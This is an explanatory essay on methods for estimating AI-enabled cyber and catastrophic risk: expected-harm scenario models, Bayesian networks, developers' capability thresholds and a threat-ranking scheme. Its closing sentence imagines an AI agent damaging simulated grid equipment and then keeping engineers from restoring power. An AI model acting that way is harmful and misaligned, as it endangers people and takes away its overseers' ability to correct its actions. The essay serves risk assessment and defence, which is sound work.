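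Each chance after the first assumes that the previous condition holds. Invented annual figures of 90%, 10% and 1%, for example, multiply to 0.09%, which falls in the band between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Doubling the last figure to 2% would move the threat up a band. The assessor therefore has to record the evidence for each figure, so that someone who disagrees can see which one to challenge.

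Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but say it leaves a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. Their own method keeps the list short by starting with attacks.

### Starting from an attack

Murray and colleagues, who mostly work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe each scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. In cybersecurity, the categories they considered give 560 combinations. They keep those that are plausible and have been common in the past, favour the ones where AI should make the most difference, and add a few novel elements. For each scenario, they estimate

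expected annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They break the chance of success down into the steps of the attack. They estimate every factor first without AI, using past incidents where possible, and then with AI.

The second estimate is harder because there are no data on how a given model changes criminals' behaviour. Murray and colleagues ask experts to work from test results. They might tell an expert the hardest coding task that a hypothetical model can reliably solve, then ask how likely a gang with that model would be to write working malware. The experts make their estimates separately, then discuss and revise them. A computer draws repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

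To check the estimates for attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that experts can spot errors in estimates about familiar attacks. They have much less experience to draw on when they estimate what a future model would add.

Modest changes can multiply. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the number of attacks each one makes, and raises the chance of success at each of five independent steps from 50% to 60%. If an attack must succeed at all five steps, the expected number of successful attacks rises about 15-fold.

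| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | AI advantages that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 2 | Technical knowledge, which lets less skilled people take part |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 10 | 30 | 3 | Speed, patience and copying |
| Chance that all five steps succeed | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 | Technical knowledge, persuasion, and patience in retrying |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | Copying, which allows simultaneous attacks, and the skill to reach larger targets |
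| Expected annual harm | $31 million | $467 million | 15 | |

Each step is 1.2 times as likely to succeed as before, so completing all five is about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as likely. Multiplying that by two and by three gives almost 15 times the expected harm.

The same arithmetic helps a defender choose between measures. Keeping the number of attacks per attacker at its old level would cut the increase from 15-fold to fivefold, while keeping the success rate at its old level would cut it to sixfold. The difference is small in this example, so the choice should depend mainly on which measure is cheaper.

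The 15-fold figure depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The new attackers may be less able than the old ones. If they succeed at only 40% of steps, the increase is about eightfold. The steps may also not be independent, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose the model is equally likely to have an 80% or a 40% success rate at each step. The average is still 60%, but the chance of completing all five steps rises to 17% and expected harm becomes 32 times the original.

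Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models ignore such dependence. One reason is that doubling the number of quantities from five to ten raises the number of pairwise correlations to estimate from ten to 45.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one scenario, ransomware attacks against smaller companies. For the other eight, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different security experts.

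With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors consistently explained the rise. The number of attacks per attacker was never the main contributor, even though it is the factor that AI's speed, patience and ability to be copied should raise most directly. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

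In the ransomware scenarios, the number of attackers grew for small companies but barely changed for large ones. This agrees with other evidence that AI first endangers targets that human attackers used to ignore. For infrastructure, more attackers turned to large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

These results are weak evidence about actual risk. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger rise than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Some apparent falls in risk arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

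The results are also out of date. In them, the best available AI could complete 55% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, but models have since beaten AISI's hardest simulated network. The NCSC has also described attackers using cheap programs that run continuously, which should increase the number of attacks. A new round of estimates might well give the number of attacks more weight.

A more basic problem, which affects many catastrophic scenarios, arises with attacks that nobody has yet tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the machinery of a uranium-processing plant. If there are no such attackers now, multiplying their number by any factor still gives zero. Experts would have to guess the future number directly, with no past cases to guide them.

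### A network that updates

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes modelling the causes of harm as a Bayesian network. Each node is something uncertain, such as a model's skill or the quality of a company's defences, and arrows show which nodes influence which. Given new evidence about one node, a computer revises the probabilities of the others.

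Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a serious attack alone. The annual chance of such an attack is 5% if it can and 1% if it can't, so the overall annual chance is 1.8%. Testers then run an exam that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 69% and the annual chance of an attack to 3.8%. The network also works in reverse. If a serious attack happened before anyone ran the exam, the chance that the model was capable would rise from 20% to 56%.

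Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates, but they model particular attacks. Jackson and colleagues instead assess whether the overall risk has crossed a limit, and they include defences among the causes. They work through the structure for phishing but don't propose a final limit.

A network can quickly require too many probabilities to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no causes could need 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. And it can only update the probabilities of causes that somebody has included, so the initial list has to be good.

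### What each starting point misses

In their September workshop report, Jackson and colleagues object to assessments that stop at capabilities. A capability is a source of risk, but how much harm it causes depends on who uses it, which targets they attack and what defences those targets have. For example, a model that can exploit a certain flaw is a serious danger to a hospital that hasn't fixed it and almost none to one that has, even though the model's test score is the same in both cases.

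This objection is strong against using a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but weaker against Wisakanto and colleagues, who include affordances and impact domains and trace each path to a harm. Wisakanto and Murray also co-wrote the September report, which describes the capability-first framework as a base on which the other methods can build. Part of the objection still holds, because a broad search produces many paths with rough estimates, and an assessor may not have time to improve them all.

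Scenarios have the opposite weakness. If a team models nine attacks, its total covers only those nine and others like them. The workshop participants suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a defender compare two measures, but a developer can't use it to show that a model is safe.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past, but argue that this may be justified over the next 12 months because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to this argument, since most attackers used familiar methods.

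The reply works better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes. Suppose familiar attacks cost $10 billion a year, and a novel attack has a 1% annual chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The novel attack probably won't happen this year, but its expected cost is $50 billion a year, five times that of the familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately because their method is likely to underestimate them.

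The case for starting with capabilities is therefore strongest for extreme harms that have no precedent. But an assessor still has to imagine those harms, and a list of aspects only makes it less likely that a whole area goes unexamined. Nobody seems to have given the same system to separate teams using each method and compared the dangers they found. Such a trial would cost little relative to what is at stake in the decisions that depend on these methods.

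No method can yet pass the usual test of a risk model, which is to compare its predictions with what happened. The workshop's participants favoured using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but both rank one defence as more helpful than another, and that shared ranking may be enough to act on.

### How AI developers combine the two

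AI developers have had to choose a method because their safety frameworks define when a model needs stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in these frameworks as of January 2026. The table gives one threshold from each company, though some companies have more than one level.

| Company | What a model must be able to do or bring about |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
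| Microsoft | Give a low- to medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold |
| Meta | Break into a company network protected by the best current practices, without human help |

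Most of these thresholds describe capabilities, but each also includes part of a scenario, such as a type of attacker or target. Meta instead starts with an outcome, describes a scenario that would lead to it, and then lists the abilities the scenario requires. It still has to test for those abilities, for example by checking whether a model can solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. In practice, developers use scenarios to choose what to test, then decide when to act based on a model's capabilities.

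*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. The paper then maps the steps from the hazard to the harm, which suggest safeguards for that scenario. It also describes each risk by seven properties, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it spreads to people who were not involved. These properties suggest safeguards that apply to many risks.

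Relying on capabilities is practical because developers can test for them before releasing a model, when they can't yet observe the harm it will cause. But the thresholds also contain words such as "meaningful" that leave room for argument. Most are simple cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe, no matter how uncertain the test result is.

The choice of baseline may be a more serious problem. Many frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available. Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by a quarter. No single increase looks alarming, but after six releases the chance is 3.8 times what it was. Comparing every model with the same baseline, people working without AI, would show the total increase.

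A few frameworks use numbers. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. A number like this makes a threshold easier to check, but it still measures help to the attacker and leaves out the victim's defences.

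### Four criteria for a ranking

A threat modeller can rank a list of possible harms without a full numerical model. Four criteria cover most of the ranking that the evidence on AI's advantages can support.

One factor in ranking threats is how large the AI's advantage would be over a defender who also uses AI, given the defences the target could realistically have by the time of an attack.

The ranking should also depend on whether the AI, alone or with human help, can complete the step it is weakest at. A threat should rank lower if every known route to it is blocked at some step than if one route is open. A threat with no open route should stay on the list, with a note of the blocked step, so that someone checks that step whenever a new model appears.

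A ranking by severity needs a stated scale, because definitions of catastrophe differ enormously. According to Jackson and colleagues, xAI's framework counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Grey and Segerie's definition requires harm to about a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. A ransomware attack could meet the $1 billion thresholds without killing anyone, so a list that mixes these definitions will group very different threats together.

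The last criterion is how soon open-weight models will have the same ability. Once they do, developers can no longer withdraw access, monitor use or repair the safeguards. The 2026 estimates from AISI and from Mantell and Stewart put open-weight models' lag at between four and seven months. If defenders need longer than that to prepare, they have to start before open-weight models gain the ability.

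Those estimates cover only learned advantages in hacking. The lag for biology or persuasion could be longer or shorter. The structural advantages have no lag beyond the time it takes to get the hardware, because anyone can already copy an open-weight model and run it all night.

The table applies the criteria to five threats. The judgements are rough, and new evidence could change any of them.

| Threat | Lead over a defender with AI | Weakest step | Possible severity | Open-weight models |
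|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Unclear, because defence depends on screening and public health | Laboratory work, which AI advice makes easier | Millions of deaths or more | Lag not well measured |
| Long regional blackout | Small at well-run companies, large at weak suppliers | Keeping the power off | Many deaths if it lasts for weeks | Able to do some of the early steps |
| Attack on widely used cryptography | Large until organisations switch to new methods | Unknown while the findings are secret | Severe disruption across many industries | Not known to have the ability |
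| Mass break-ins at small organisations | Large, because many have no AI defender | Already passed | Mostly financial, unless many essential services fail together | Already in use |
| Mass political persuasion | Unmeasured | Getting people's attention | Indirect | Already able to persuade |

A ranking for catastrophic risk should put the pandemic first because it could be much more severe than the break-ins, which are currently the most likely threat. This holds even though laboratory work still stops most people from causing a pandemic. The blackout comes next. Attackers already complete its early steps, and electricity companies can strengthen the remaining obstacle. The cryptographic attack is hard to rank while its details are secret, but organisations can't wait for those details because replacing their cryptography takes years. The break-ins should rank above persuasion because they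 could provide the access needed for a blackout.

A threat modeller can test how firm a ranking of threats is by working out how large an error would reverse it. Suppose one threat has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, and another has a one-in-100 chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected deaths are 10,000 a year and 100 a year. The first threat ranks higher unless its probability has been overestimated, relative to the second's, by a factor of more than 100. If an error of a factor of two would reverse a ranking, the team should spend its next month of testing on the least certain estimate.

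The ranking will also need revising as models and defences change. The workshop's participants preferred to tie revisions to events, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, rather than to fixed dates alone. For the blackout, a good trigger would be a test in which an AI agent damaged simulated grid equipment and then kept engineers from restoring power.
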